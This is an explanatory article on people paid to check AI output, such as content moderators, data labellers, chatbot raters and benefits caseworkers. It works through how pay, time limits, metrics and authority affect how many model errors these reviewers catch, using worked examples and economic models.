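# People who check AI output: how pay, time, metrics and authority affect the errors they catch

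## What people who check model output do, and how error detection is measured

In human review of model output, a person is paid to check what an AI model produces, before or after a company or public body uses it. This reviewer may be a content moderator who confirms or reverses a software flag on a video, a data labeller who accepts or corrects a label that a model has proposed, or a caseworker who signs a decision that a model has drafted. Organisations employ reviewers because models make mistakes, and they tend to assume that a reviewer will notice when an output is wrong. Testing how far that assumption holds requires measurement and a careful definition of what counts as catching an error.

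### Moderators, labellers and signing professionals

YouTube's software scans uploads for likely breaches of the site's rules. It may act alone when its confidence is high, but YouTube says that in most cases it sends the video to a trained reviewer before any action. The reviewer watches the video, compares it with the relevant policy and then removes it, restricts it to adults or leaves it up. YouTube allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic material, so footage of a street killing that would otherwise break the rule on violence may be allowed in a documentary. Google also uses reviewers' decisions to train the flagging software, according to its *Transparency Report*.

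Reviewers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, do similar work. Meta's *How review teams work* describes a queue of posts for each reviewer. Some were missed by the software, and others depend on context that software handles badly, such as a remark that is bullying between strangers but a joke between friends. A reviewer who cannot decide a case can send it to specialists.

Human moderators handle a shrinking share of moderation decisions. TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review in a period ending in December 2025, according to company figures reported by Social Media Today. At Meta, language models replaced about half of all human moderation requests in 2025, and the company planned to pass 90% for some content types within the following year, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation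 rollout is too fast*. Meta (2026) says that people will keep making the riskiest decisions, including those on appeals from users whose accounts it has disabled. If so, the cases left for people will be harder than average, and the model's mistakes will probably be more common among them than among its outputs as a whole.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a typical data-labelling task in an experiment. The screen shows a table from a company's report and, above it, a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI. Is this correct?" (Scope 3 means indirect emissions along the company's value chain.) The labeller clicks "Correct", or clicks "Incorrect" and types in another value. To decide, the labeller has to find the right row and year, then check that the figure covers the whole company, is an absolute amount rather than a percentage,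 and is in tonnes. Having the AI suggest an answer first is called pre-annotation, and it is popular because confirming a label takes less time than producing one.

Some labellers, usually called raters, judge a model's whole answers. Cox's *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026) uses leaked documents to describe one such operation at OpenAI, where hundreds of contractors read real conversations between users and ChatGPT. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and sees the user's prompt without the username, sometimes with a summary of the user's past requests. The contractor summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of answers. *Oui, il y a vraiment des humains chez OpenAI*, from the French technology news site Clubic, adds that there are four answers, and that the rater must note at least three points that match or miss the behaviour OpenAI intends and score each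 answer from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve). Raters should take extra care with medical, legal and financial answers that cite no sources, and they have instructions to escalate tasks that raise safety concerns or contain personal information.

Project Lily's raters mostly judge the style of an answer. International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily* lists less flattery, fewer emojis and more restrained language among the project's aims. One of the instruction guides that Cox saw asks for "helpful and accurate assistance", but Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* says the project does not grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes. If so, an answer with the right tone but a subtly wrong tax rule could earn a 6 from a rater who followed the guide exactly. One reviewer also complained that the guidelines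 keep changing and often contradict themselves, so what counts as an error one week may pass the next.

Other rating jobs involve output that can be checked against a source. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reprints Varsha Bansal's article on the people who rate Google's AI. Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas, took a job as a "writing analyst" in 2024 and found that she was to rate and moderate AI-generated content. Her early tasks included meeting notes and chats that Google's Gemini had summarised. A rater who has the original text can establish that a sentence in the summary is false.

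Some checkers are professionals who sign off on a decision. Beck and colleagues mention radiologists who review scans flagged by an AI system, and judges who consider algorithmic risk assessments. In an invented example from a benefits office, a model reads an applicant's file and drafts a letter refusing the claim because the applicant's income is over the limit. The caseworker can sign the letter, change it or send the file back. Reading the letter takes a minute and will expose a wrong name or a garbled sentence. But if the model has counted a one-off insurance payment as monthly income, the letter will still read well. Only a caseworker who opens the bank statements will find that mistake, and the signature doesn't show whether the caseworker opened them.

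### Counting the errors that reviewers catch

All these cases can be classified by whether the output was right before review and whether the reviewer accepted it, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Model's output is correct | Model's output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer accepts it** | Correct acceptance | Escaped error |
| **Reviewer marks it as wrong** | False alarm | Detected error |

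The table's left-hand column holds the model's correct outputs, and the right-hand column holds its wrong ones. The *model error rate* is the share of all outputs that are wrong. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer marks as wrong, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer marks as wrong. An *escaped error* is a wrong output that passes review and goes into use. An *override* is any decision to reject or change an output, so the bottom row consists entirely of overrides, including mistaken ones. Beck and colleagues use the same table but call the false alarm rate "overcorrection". Their "undercorrection" is the share of wrong suggestions that the labeller accepts, or one minus the detection rate.

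In content moderation, the output under review is the software's claim that a post breaks the rules, so a moderator who detects a model error leaves the post up, and an escaped error is a harmless post that comes down. Violations that the software never flagged do not appear in the moderator's table unless a user reports them or someone samples the unflagged posts. Published figures have the same gap. According to the European Commission, EU law requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, and TikTok has said that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions proved correct. That implies a model error rate of 2.4% among the decisions to act, but it does not measure how much violating material the software missed.

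Meta's newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human moderators and caught 10% more violations in company tests, a spokesperson said in *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. Both numbers are relative, so 13% fewer mistakes could mean an error rate of 8.7% instead of 10%, or 0.87% instead of 1%. Neither of Meta's numbers is a detection rate for the people who check the systems' decisions.

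The detection rate does not measure whether errors are corrected. A labeller may rightly reject an output of 533 and then enter another wrong number. The rate counts this as a success although the dataset still contains an error, so assessing the finished dataset also requires checking the replacements.

Filling in the right-hand column is harder, because somebody has to know which outputs were wrong. Beck and colleagues could use labels that experts had settled in two rounds beforehand. An organisation with a live queue has no such labels. It can have a more careful auditor redo a sample, or it can deliberately insert wrong outputs, called planted errors, into the queue. Agreement between reviewers is a poor substitute here. Beck and colleagues point out that several people who have all seen the same suggestion may agree because of it, and that the errors left over from pre-annotation follow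 more of a pattern than those of people who label unaided.

Project Lily's scores are ratings on a scale, so to measure error detection, someone has to choose a cutoff for counting an output as marked wrong, say 3 out of 7, and decide which faults the cutoff is supposed to catch. The same rater would have one detection rate for flattery and a different one for false statements.

### One thousand outputs, fifty of them wrong

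Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs and 50 of them are wrong, an error rate of 5%. One reviewer approves everything. Another catches 40% of the errors and raises a false alarm on 2% of the correct outputs. A third, more thorough reviewer catches 80% of the errors and raises a false alarm on 4% of the correct outputs. Overall accuracy is the share of the 1,000 outputs that a reviewer judged correctly.

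| Reviewer | Errors caught (of 50) | Escaped errors | False alarms (of 950) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 50 | 0 | 95.0% |
| 40% detection, 2% false alarms | 20 | 30 | 19 | 95.1% |
| 80% detection, 4% false alarms | 40 | 10 | 38 | 95.2% |

The accuracy of a reviewer who never opened a case is within 0.2 percentage points of the accuracy of one who caught four errors in five. In practice, this difference would be too small to detect, because chance alone gives a reviewer's accuracy over 1,000 cases a standard error of about 0.7 points, more than three times the largest difference in the table. The detection rates are based on only 50 wrong outputs and have standard errors of at most about 7 points, but the rates are 40 points apart.

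A little algebra shows where the differences go. Write $e$ for the model error rate, $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false alarm rate. Overall accuracy is then

$$1 - e(1-d) - (1-e)f$$

and blanket approval, with $d$ and $f$ both zero, scores $1-e$. Checking improves on blanket approval only if $ed$ is larger than $(1-e)f$, which means that the detection rate must exceed the false alarm rate by a factor of more than $(1-e)/e$. At a 5% error rate that factor is 19. Both of the checking reviewers have a ratio of 20, so both come out barely ahead. Raise the more searching reviewer's false alarms from 4% to 5% and overall accuracy drops to about 94.3%, which is worse than signing everything, with 40 of the 50 errors still caught.

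This problem gets worse as models make fewer errors. At an error rate of 2.4%, which TikTok's numbers imply, the factor is about 41. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 4% of correct items would then be 95.6% accurate, two percentage points below one who approved every item unread.

Overall accuracy gives a false alarm and an escaped error equal weight, although they seldom do equal harm. A false alarm on the benefits letter means someone has to check the file again, while an escaped error means the applicant loses the money. If one escaped error does as much harm as ten false alarms, the three reviewers' mistakes do as much harm as 500, 319 and 138 false alarms respectively, a much clearer difference than their overall accuracy showed. In other settings false alarms may do more harm, for instance where every override delays an urgent decision, so someone has to choose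 the weights for each setting.

An organisation that inspects only the overrides will not do much better, because that sample leaves out the errors reviewers miss. The middle reviewer overrides 39 outputs, 20 of them correctly, and misses 30 errors. The more thorough reviewer overrides 78, 40 of them correctly, and misses 10. Both are right in about half of their overrides, so they look equally accurate even though the second catches twice as many errors.

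### Overreliance and automation bias

Reviewers let errors through for more than one reason. *Overreliance* means accepting a model's output when the reviewer's own judgment would have been better. A labeller who would have read the right figure off the table unaided, but clicks "Correct" on the wrong one because it was already there, is overrelying on the model. A labeller who does not understand the difference between the emission categories would have gone wrong anyway. Both errors escape, so the detection rate does not distinguish the two cases. Telling them apart requires a comparison with the same people, or similar ones, working without the suggestion. *Automation bias*, the general tendency to favour automated decisions and recommendations, underlies overreliance. Earlier studies that Beck and colleagues cite found it to be stronger when a system has performed well and when people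 see its strengths before its weaknesses. Beck and colleagues also draw several explanations from research on checking coded survey answers. People save mental effort, rely on rules of thumb, trust a source that they like or think competent, and expect a system to follow some logic, so they read sense into its mistakes. Researchers have also described the opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, in which people turn against a system after watching it fail, even one that does better than humans overall. In a reviewer, this would presumably appear as a high false alarm rate.

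### Four conditions of the job

Employers have limited influence over such habits of mind, but they set reviewers' pay, time, metrics and authority. These directly affect whether reviewers can check output and have a reason to.

The benefits caseworker first needs time, since the bank statements take longer to read than the letter. The usual measure is *handling time*, the time from opening a case to deciding it. *Pay for throughput* rises with the number of cases closed or falls when a case takes longer. *Pay for judgment* does not fall when a reviewer takes the time needed or says no, and it may rise with correct decisions. Reviewers are often paid by an *outsourcer*, a firm that employs them on behalf of a platform or AI developer. According to Clubic, a company called Mercor pays Project Lily's contractors. Metrics are the numbers a manager uses to judge the reviewer, such as cases closed,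 handling time or a *quality score*, the share of audited decisions that match the auditor's. A quality score is a form of overall accuracy, and it has the weakness shown in the example above when the audited cases are a random sample.

*Authority to refuse* means the power to reject an output, skip it, escalate it or stop the process, without loss of pay or standing. Several of the jobs described so far include some version of this power. YouTube's reviewers can leave a flagged video up, and Meta's can escalate. In its public instructions, *Classifying an assistant reply*, LAION asks volunteers who rate chatbot-style answers for an open dataset to skip a reply if they cannot determine its factual accuracy. Whether reviewers can use such powers freely depends on how doing so affects their pay and metrics.

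A review produces only a signature when the reviewer's decision does not depend on whether the output was right. In the table's terms, the detection rate is then no higher than the false alarm rate. The simplest case is a reviewer who approves everything, which makes both rates zero. Another is a reviewer who rejects one item in twenty at random. The override rate would be 5%, the same as the model's error rate in the example, but the rejected items would include on average only two or three of the 50 errors. Review also produces only a signature when the reviewer does find errors but the organisation uses the rejected outputs anyway.

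A reviewer can also have an AI model do the checking. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relays a 404 Media report that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. A second model might well catch some of the first one's mistakes, but its judgments would be recorded as a human's.

A low override rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is catching errors. If a model has a 0.1% error rate, a perfect reviewer would override one output in a thousand, but a reviewer who had stopped reading the outputs might override just as few.

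## Why pay per case can make it rational to stop checking

Pay alone can give a reviewer a reason to stop reading outputs. Suppose an outsourcer pays a *piece rate* of $0.50, a fixed sum for each case however long it takes. A reviewer who glances at each output for 30 seconds closes 120 cases an hour and earns $60. A reviewer who spends four minutes on each, opening the source and comparing it with the output, closes 15 cases an hour and earns $7.50. These numbers are illustrative, and real piece rates may leave a smaller gap, but under any piece rate, spending longer on each case lowers the reviewer's hourly earnings.

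### The fine that would make care pay

A careful check takes three and a half minutes longer than a glance. A reviewer who only glances earns $1 a minute, so each careful check costs the reviewer $3.50 in lost pay.

In return, the careful reviewer avoids some fines. Suppose 5% of the model's outputs are wrong and careful checking raises the detection rate from 10% to 80%. A careful check then catches an error that a glance would miss in 3.5% of cases (5% times 70%). If the outsourcer audits 2% of cases, it would have found 2% of those misses, which is 0.07% of all cases, or about one in 1,400. Careful checking therefore saves the reviewer an average of 0.07% of the fine for a missed error per case. For that saving to exceed $3.50, the fine must be more than $5,000, the fee for 10,000 cases.

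In general, care pays when

$$F > \frac{g}{e\,(d_1-d_0)\,a}$$

where $F$ is the penalty per missed error, $g$ is what one careful check forgoes, $e$ is the model error rate, $d_0$ and $d_1$ are the detection rates of a glance and a careful check, and $a$ is the share of cases that someone audits.

The $5,000 holds only if the reviewer can spend the saved minutes on something that pays as well and carries no fines, such as another client's queue that nobody audits. If the minutes go to seven more glances in the same queue, every one of them is another chance to miss an error. Eight glances earn $4.00 and carry an expected 0.72% of a fine, while one careful check earns $0.50 and carries 0.02%. The difference is 0.70% of a fine, so care pays once the fine is above $500. Changing one input at a time gives these thresholds:

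| Change to the example | Saved time carries no fines | Saved time goes to more glances |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 | $500 |
| Outsourcer audits 20% of cases | $500 | $50 |
| Model error rate is 1% | $25,000 | $2,500 |
| Model error rate is 20% | $1,250 | $125 |
| Careful check takes one minute | $714 | $313 |
| Care lifts detection only to 40% | $11,667 | $530 |
| Piece rate is $1.00 | $10,000 | $1,000 |

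The last row shows that a higher piece rate makes the problem worse, because checkers give up more pay for every minute they spend checking. Under an hourly wage with no quota, they lose no money by checking carefully.

Heavy fines would also penalize careful reviewers. A careful reviewer in the example still misses one error per 100 cases. With a $5,000 fine and a 2% audit, those misses cost $1.00 per case on average, twice the fee, so the reviewer would do better to quit. With a $500 fine, the reviewer keeps $0.40 per case, or $6 an hour. An employer who wants reviewers to spend four minutes on each case has to pay them for that time, even if it also fines them for missed errors.

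The rows for different error rates illustrate a more general result from *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026), which builds on work by Bastani and Cachon. The paper considers a worker whose pay depends only on whether the final answers are correct. If pay rises linearly with correct answers and the worker is neutral towards risk, the expected pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to one over the model's error rate. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 0.5% therefore raises that lower bound tenfold. At 0.5%, someone who accepts everything is right 99.5% of the time, so pay for correct answers mostly rewards the model's work. The paper also proves that under more complex pay formulas, including those that use spot checks and agreement between workers, the required pay may grow more slowly but still has no upper limit as the error rate approaches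 zero.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying a bonus for catching them. If the outsourcer plants errors in 2% of cases, careful checking raises the chance of catching one by 1.4 percentage points per case (2% times the 70-point gain in detection), however good the model is. A bonus of $250 would then cover the $3.50. But Yin and colleagues assume that each worker has a set number of tasks. With an open queue, a reviewer who glances at eight cases (10% detection) catches as many planted errors on average as one who checks a single case carefully (80% detection), and earns seven more fees. No bonus is then large enough to make careful checking pay better. A fine for missing planted errors would still work, because the reviewer who glances misses many more of them.

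### The acceptance rule

A formula by Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, expresses the same trade-off in terms of probabilities. A person sees an AI's answer, along with how confident the AI is, and either accepts the answer or solves the case independently. The formula has five symbols:

- $P_{AI}$ is the probability that the AI's answer is right.
- $P_H$ is the probability that the person gets the right answer by solving the case.
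- $\gamma$ (gamma) is the person's reward when the final decision is right.
- $\beta$ (beta) is the person's penalty when it is wrong.
- $\lambda$ (lambda) is what solving costs the person in time and mental effort.

Accepting brings an expected payoff of $P_{AI}\gamma-(1-P_{AI})\beta$. Solving brings $P_H\gamma-(1-P_H)\beta-\lambda$, since the effort costs the same whether or not the answer turns out right. The person accepts when the first payoff is at least as large as the second. Both contain $-\beta$, which cancels, leaving $P_{AI}(\gamma+\beta)\ge P_H(\gamma+\beta)-\lambda$. Dividing by $\gamma+\beta$ gives

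$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\beta}$$

The fraction is how far the AI's probability of being right can fall below the person's before the person stops accepting its answer. Its denominator is the person's total stake in the decision, which is the difference between the reward and the penalty. As long as effort is a burden, the fraction is above zero, and a person who knows both probabilities exactly will sometimes accept an answer they could have improved on. This is overreliance by definition, even though it involves no bias or misplaced trust.

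The rule applies to the fifty-cent case if the alternative to a careful check is a glance rather than accepting the output unchecked. The final output is right 95.5% of the time after a glance and 99% after a careful check, a gain of 3.5 percentage points. The extra effort costs the checker $3.50, so a careful check is worthwhile only if more than $100 is at stake on each decision. Because the outsourcer audits only one decision in fifty, the amount at stake on each audited decision would have to exceed $5,000.

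Holstein and colleagues then add a bonus for solving a case independently and correctly. The bias disappears when the bonus equals $\lambda/P_H$, the cost of the effort divided by the person's chance of success. Hard cases therefore need larger bonuses, because they take more effort and the person is less likely to succeed. When they tested bonuses on 180 people, the result depended on which cases carried a bonus.

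### How long it pays to look

A reviewer who doesn't accept an output outright still has to decide when to stop looking. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, an October preprint by an independent researcher, treats this as a search problem and takes the mathematics from Koopman's work for the US Navy in the 1940s. If an output contains an error, the chance of finding it within $V$ minutes is

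$$s(V) = 1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. With a $\kappa$ of five minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen.

Lijo counts all costs in minutes. An error that the reviewer finds takes $R$ minutes to repair, and one that escapes costs somebody $c$ minutes later on. If the model error rate is $q$, the expected total for a case is

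$$V + q\,[\,s(V)R + (1-s(V))\,c\,]$$

One more minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute of expected trouble. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best checking time,

$$V^* = \kappa \ln\frac{q}{q^\dagger}, \qquad q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{c-R}$$

The threshold $q^\dagger$ is the model error rate at which checking stops being worthwhile. Below it the best checking time is zero.

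If $\kappa$ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and an escaped error loses 600 minutes, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, the best checking time is 5 × ln(11.8), or about 12.3 minutes. The first minute of checking has roughly a 2% chance of finding an error, and each find saves 590 minutes, so that minute saves almost 12 minutes on average. The saving falls as the search goes on, and after 12.3 minutes, another minute of checking saves only about one minute.

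If the reviewer bears only 60 of the 600 minutes because another department handles the complaints, the reviewer's threshold becomes 5/50, or 10%, which is exactly the model's error rate. The first minute of checking then saves the reviewer at most one minute, so the reviewer's best checking time is zero. But for the organisation, 12.3 minutes of checking reduces the average time lost per case from 60 minutes to about 18, including the checking itself, repairs and the errors that still escape.

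Buying a better model does not reduce the share of errors that a well-informed reviewer lets through as long as the model error rate stays above the threshold. That share stays at the threshold rate, 0.85% of all outputs in the ten-hour example. If the model error rate drops from 10% to 1%, the reviewer cuts the check from 12.3 minutes to under one and lets just as many errors through. Making errors easier to find has more effect. If clearer links to the source halve $\kappa$, the reviewer who bears the full ten hours checks for about eight minutes and lets through half as many errors. Even the reviewer who bears only 60 minutes now has reason to check for about 1.7 minutes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises experiments with similar findings, in which participants engaged more when verification took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more salient.

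Wrong beliefs about the model's error rate make the problem worse. If the reviewer in the ten-hour example believes the model is wrong 1% of the time when it is actually wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer saves about 12 minutes a case but lets ten times as many errors through. Dealing with those errors turns the saving into a net loss of 33.5 minutes a case. A supervisor who looked only at handling time would still count this reviewer among the best on the team.

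Lijo's own experiment tested AI reviewers rather than people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs, each with nine figures on three companies, against the companies' filings. The prompt counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so a full check was worthwhile whenever more than 4.5% of the briefs contained an error. The AI checked more as the stated error rate rose, but it almost always looked up either all nine figures or none. At a stated rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews, and from 10% upwards it checked everything in every review. In another part of the experiment, 30% of the drafts were wrong but the prompt put the rate at 3%. The AI looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the prompt gave the true rate. This is good evidence that a language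 model will follow the trade-off set out in its prompt, but very weak evidence about a tired moderator, who isn't given those numbers.

The closest results for people that Lijo discusses come from an experiment on management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who chose a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They may have trusted the model too much, or they may have judged it accurately but had little to lose from a wrong answer. Lijo points out that the published data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

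### Doing the case by hand or handing it over

So far the reviewer has started from the model's output. But a labeller can also read the table first and ignore the suggested number, and a caseworker can work out an applicant's income before opening the draft letter. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, March 2026) allows for this by describing a worker who chooses how often to hand a task to the AI and how much effort to put into verifying the result.

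For any given level of verification effort, the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks handed to the AI. If the payoff rises with that share, the worker does best to hand over every task, and if it falls, to hand over none. A small change in the worker's skill or in the AI can therefore switch the worker from handing over nothing to handing over everything, or the reverse.

In an example from Huang and his co-authors, a worker is right 75% of the time alone and an AI is right 65% of the time. The worker gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure, a difference of 14 units, so the worker's ten-point advantage over the AI is worth 1.4 units per task. If doing the task by hand takes effort worth 1.3 units, the worker does it by hand, but if it takes 1.5, the worker hands it to the AI. Workers who are poor at spotting the AI's mistakes, roughly the bottom sixth of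 the model's ability scale, then don't verify its output at all. Their success rate drops from 75% to 65% because of a difference of 0.2 units in effort. The difference between success and failure is 26 units for the employer, so it loses 2.6 units per task, while the worker's saved effort is worth only 0.45 to it.

Workers switch suddenly from doing the task by hand to handing it to the AI. Among those who already use the AI, verification effort falls gradually to zero as checking becomes less worthwhile. An employer may still see checking stop abruptly when a worker makes the switch, because the worker was also checking the case while doing it by hand.

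A better AI can make the result worse. Consider a worker who does a task by hand with 75% success, which takes 1.0 unit of effort. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, the worker's advantage over it is worth only 0.7 units, less than the effort, so the worker now hands the task over. If the worker is also poor at spotting errors, the success rate falls from 75% to 70%.

One remedy in the paper is to pay for verification directly. In the illustration, each unit of verification effort costs the worker 1 unit, and the employer pays an extra 0.2 units for it, which offsets a fifth of the cost. The minimum checking ability at which verification is worthwhile for the worker then falls by a fifth, and the AI lowers the quality of the work for fewer combinations of skills. The worker earns the reward whether or not the output contained an error, so the incentive does not weaken as errors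 become rare. However, Huang and colleagues note that the employer has to be able to observe the effort. Software can record that a caseworker opened the bank statements and for how long, but not whether the caseworker read them, so paying for recorded minutes would probably encourage caseworkers to leave documents open without reading them.

### Paying for what is easy to count

Piece rates appeal to employers partly because closed cases are easier to measure than careful reading. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) model jobs in which the employer can measure only some parts of the work. In most of their analysis, the worker's burden depends on the total attention given to all the parts, so a reward for one part draws attention away from the others. They mention production workers on piece rates, who may produce more but at lower quality, and teachers whose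 pay depends on test scores, who may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking.

"Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) shows that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives. The harder it is to measure one part of the job, the weaker the incentives should be on the parts that compete with it for attention. An employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by removing the rewards for whatever competes with it. In the fifty-cent example, the employer can remove the competing reward by switching to an hourly wage, which eliminates the $3.50 without anyone having to measure care.

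Switching to an hourly wage doesn't give reviewers more time if a quota keeps them at the same pace. A quota of 120 cases an hour leaves 30 seconds a case, just as the piece rate did. A fixed wage without such a quota gives reviewers time to check but no financial reason to do it, so checking depends on supervision or on their wanting to do the work well. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving one worker the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another worker the rest. A platform could pay per case for obvious spam and by the hour for posts that need context to judge, if it can tell them apart before review.

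The pressure to keep reviews short may grow as models get cheaper. The theoretical paper *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. In its equations, the cost of automation falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, and doubling the computing power halves it. Computing power does not affect the cost of verification, which depends on the expert's wage, the expert's experience and how long a mistake takes to come to light. That may be milliseconds for a program that fails to compile and years for a bad investment. More experience makes verification faster, but if experts' wages rise faster than their speed, verification becomes more expensive.

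Suppose a model drafts a letter for $1.00 and a person checks it for $2.00. The check is two-thirds of the total cost. If the draft falls to $0.10, the check becomes 95% of the total although its price hasn't changed, and a manager looking for savings has little else to cut. Catalini and colleagues expect a widening set of tasks that firms can afford to automate but not to verify, and they expect firms to deploy the results anyway. However, their equations assume that verification costs fall slowly, which they did not measure. Better source links or checking tools might also lower the cost of verification, as a lower $\kappa$ does in Lijo's model. Catalini and colleagues doubt that AI checkers will solve the problem, because the checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks.

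### Pride, blame and errors that nobody can find

Many people work carefully even when their pay gives them no reason to. The formulas can include this by adding the value a reviewer places on catching an error. In the fifty-cent example, a careful check costs the reviewer $3.50 and catches 0.035 extra errors on average, so a reviewer will check without the threat of a fine if catching one more error is worth at least $100 to them. A caseworker who can picture the family behind the file might well value it that highly. Fewer people would feel that way about an emissions figure in a dataset, especially at a cost of $52.50 an hour. Under an hourly wage without a quota, a small amount of pride is enough to keep a reviewer checking, but pride is less likely to be enough as the piece rate makes checking more expensive.

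Academic peer review depends largely on this sort of motive. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) describes reviewers who often receive little direct payment and whose effort depends on professional norms, reputation and how burdensome the reviewing feels. Generative AI has made it easy to produce something that looks like a review, and the paper cites evidence that reviewers who use AI engage less with authors' replies. Pride may also change with the work. In studies reviewed by Holstein and colleagues, Liang and colleagues found that the effect of money on effort depended on how interesting workers found the task, and Wu and colleagues found that working with AI often improved performance but could undermine workers' intrinsic motivation. If people find checking AI drafts duller than writing their own, an employer cannot count on them to take the same care.

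Fear of blame is easier to include in the formulas, as a larger penalty or a larger share of the downstream cost. A caseworker who expects to explain a wrongful refusal to a tribunal has much more at stake than a labeller whose mistake goes unnoticed among a million training examples. But fear of blame only has this effect if reviewers expect the blame to reach them. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, shallow review becomes rational when a missed defect feels remote, even for someone who means to be careful.

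Fear of blame can also lead reviewers to reject correct outputs, which these models mostly leave out. Neither Lijo's model nor the $5,000 calculation includes false alarms. If the outsourcer fines missed errors but not false alarms, the reviewer does best by rejecting every output after a glance. That catches every error, takes 30 seconds and never leads to a fine. If managers question every override but never an acceptance, it is safest to accept every output. Reviewers must be open to blame for both missed errors and false alarms before fear of blame will make them check.

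The search model assumes that a reviewer who looks for long enough will find any error, so errors that no effort would reveal are its hardest case. Suppose that half of the AI's errors are invisible to the reviewer, perhaps because the file lacks the document that would contradict the draft. In the ten-hour example, the best checking time falls from 12.3 minutes to about 8.9, because a minute of checking finds fewer errors on average. Almost 6% of outputs now go out wrong, compared with 0.85% before, and the reviewer could not have found most of those errors.

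Fines work badly under these conditions because careful and careless reviewers pay equally for the invisible errors. In the fifty-cent example, if half of the errors are invisible and care therefore raises detection from 5% to only 40%, the break-even fine doubles to $10,000. A careful reviewer would then lose an average of $6.00 in fines per fifty-cent case. Bonuses have a similar limit. Ho and colleagues, cited by Holstein and colleagues, found that performance pay raised quality only in tasks where extra effort makes a difference.

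It takes a lot of data to establish whether effort makes a difference in a particular job. To illustrate how to fit their model to data, Huang and colleagues use the records of one clinician who read 38 patient cases, once alone and once with an AI's output. They infer that the clinician put in about 90% of the maximum verification effort but detected only 9.3% of the AI's errors. The AI alone was right in 14 of the 38 cases and the clinician with the AI in 15, so the estimate rests on a difference of one patient, and it would be unwise to conclude from it that effort hardly helps in this job.

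## How much time a case needs

Even a motivated reviewer needs enough time to check each case. An organisation can set that time by measuring how long a careful check takes, and then work out how many reviewers it needs. Or it can divide its current reviewers' hours by the number of cases, but the resulting time per case does not depend on what the cases contain.

### Timing careful work

To set a time allowance, a manager can time experienced reviewers as they check a random sample of cases from the live queue against their sources, with no quota. The timings are useful only if the reviewers catch most of the errors, so the manager should plant errors in some of the sample or have a second reviewer redo it. Old handling-time logs are a poor substitute because they record how long people took under the previous quota.

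Suppose that of 100 sampled cases, 70 take two minutes, 20 take six and 10 take twenty. The average is 4.6 minutes and the median is two. The average is the right number for planning staffing levels but a bad limit for single cases. A timer set to 4.6 minutes would cut off 30 of the 100 checks, and the ten longest would get less than a quarter of the time they need. It is safer to let reviewers take as long as each case needs and to compare the average with the plan over a week or a month. If the queue can sort cases by difficulty beforehand, each type can have its own time limit.

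The number of reviewers then follows from

$$N = \frac{n\,\bar t}{60\,h\,u}$$

where $n$ is the number of cases a day, $\bar t$ is the average time in minutes, $h$ is the number of hours in a shift that a reviewer can spend on cases, and $u$ is the share of those hours that the plan fills. At 1,000 cases a day, the sample implies 4,600 minutes of work, or about 77 hours. If breaks, training and changes to the guidelines leave six hours of an eight-hour shift, 13 reviewers could just manage it. But they would fall behind on any day with more cases than usual, or harder ones, and would then have to hurry to catch up. Filling only 80% of their hours raises the number to 16.

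The time allowed per case has to change when the mix of cases does. If software takes over the 700 easy cases, the queue shrinks by 70% but the work shrinks by only 30%, because the other 300 cases take 3,200 of the 4,600 minutes. The average time per case rises from 4.6 to 10.7 minutes. A manager at a platform where models now make most moderation decisions might cut the team in proportion to the queue, but the remaining reviewers would then have less than half the time they need.

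### Dividing the queue by the staff

If the same organisation has six reviewers, they have 36 hours a day for 1,000 cases, or 2.2 minutes each, which is enough for the easy cases. If they check all 700 easy cases properly, they have about two and a half minutes left for each of the other 300, some of which take twenty.

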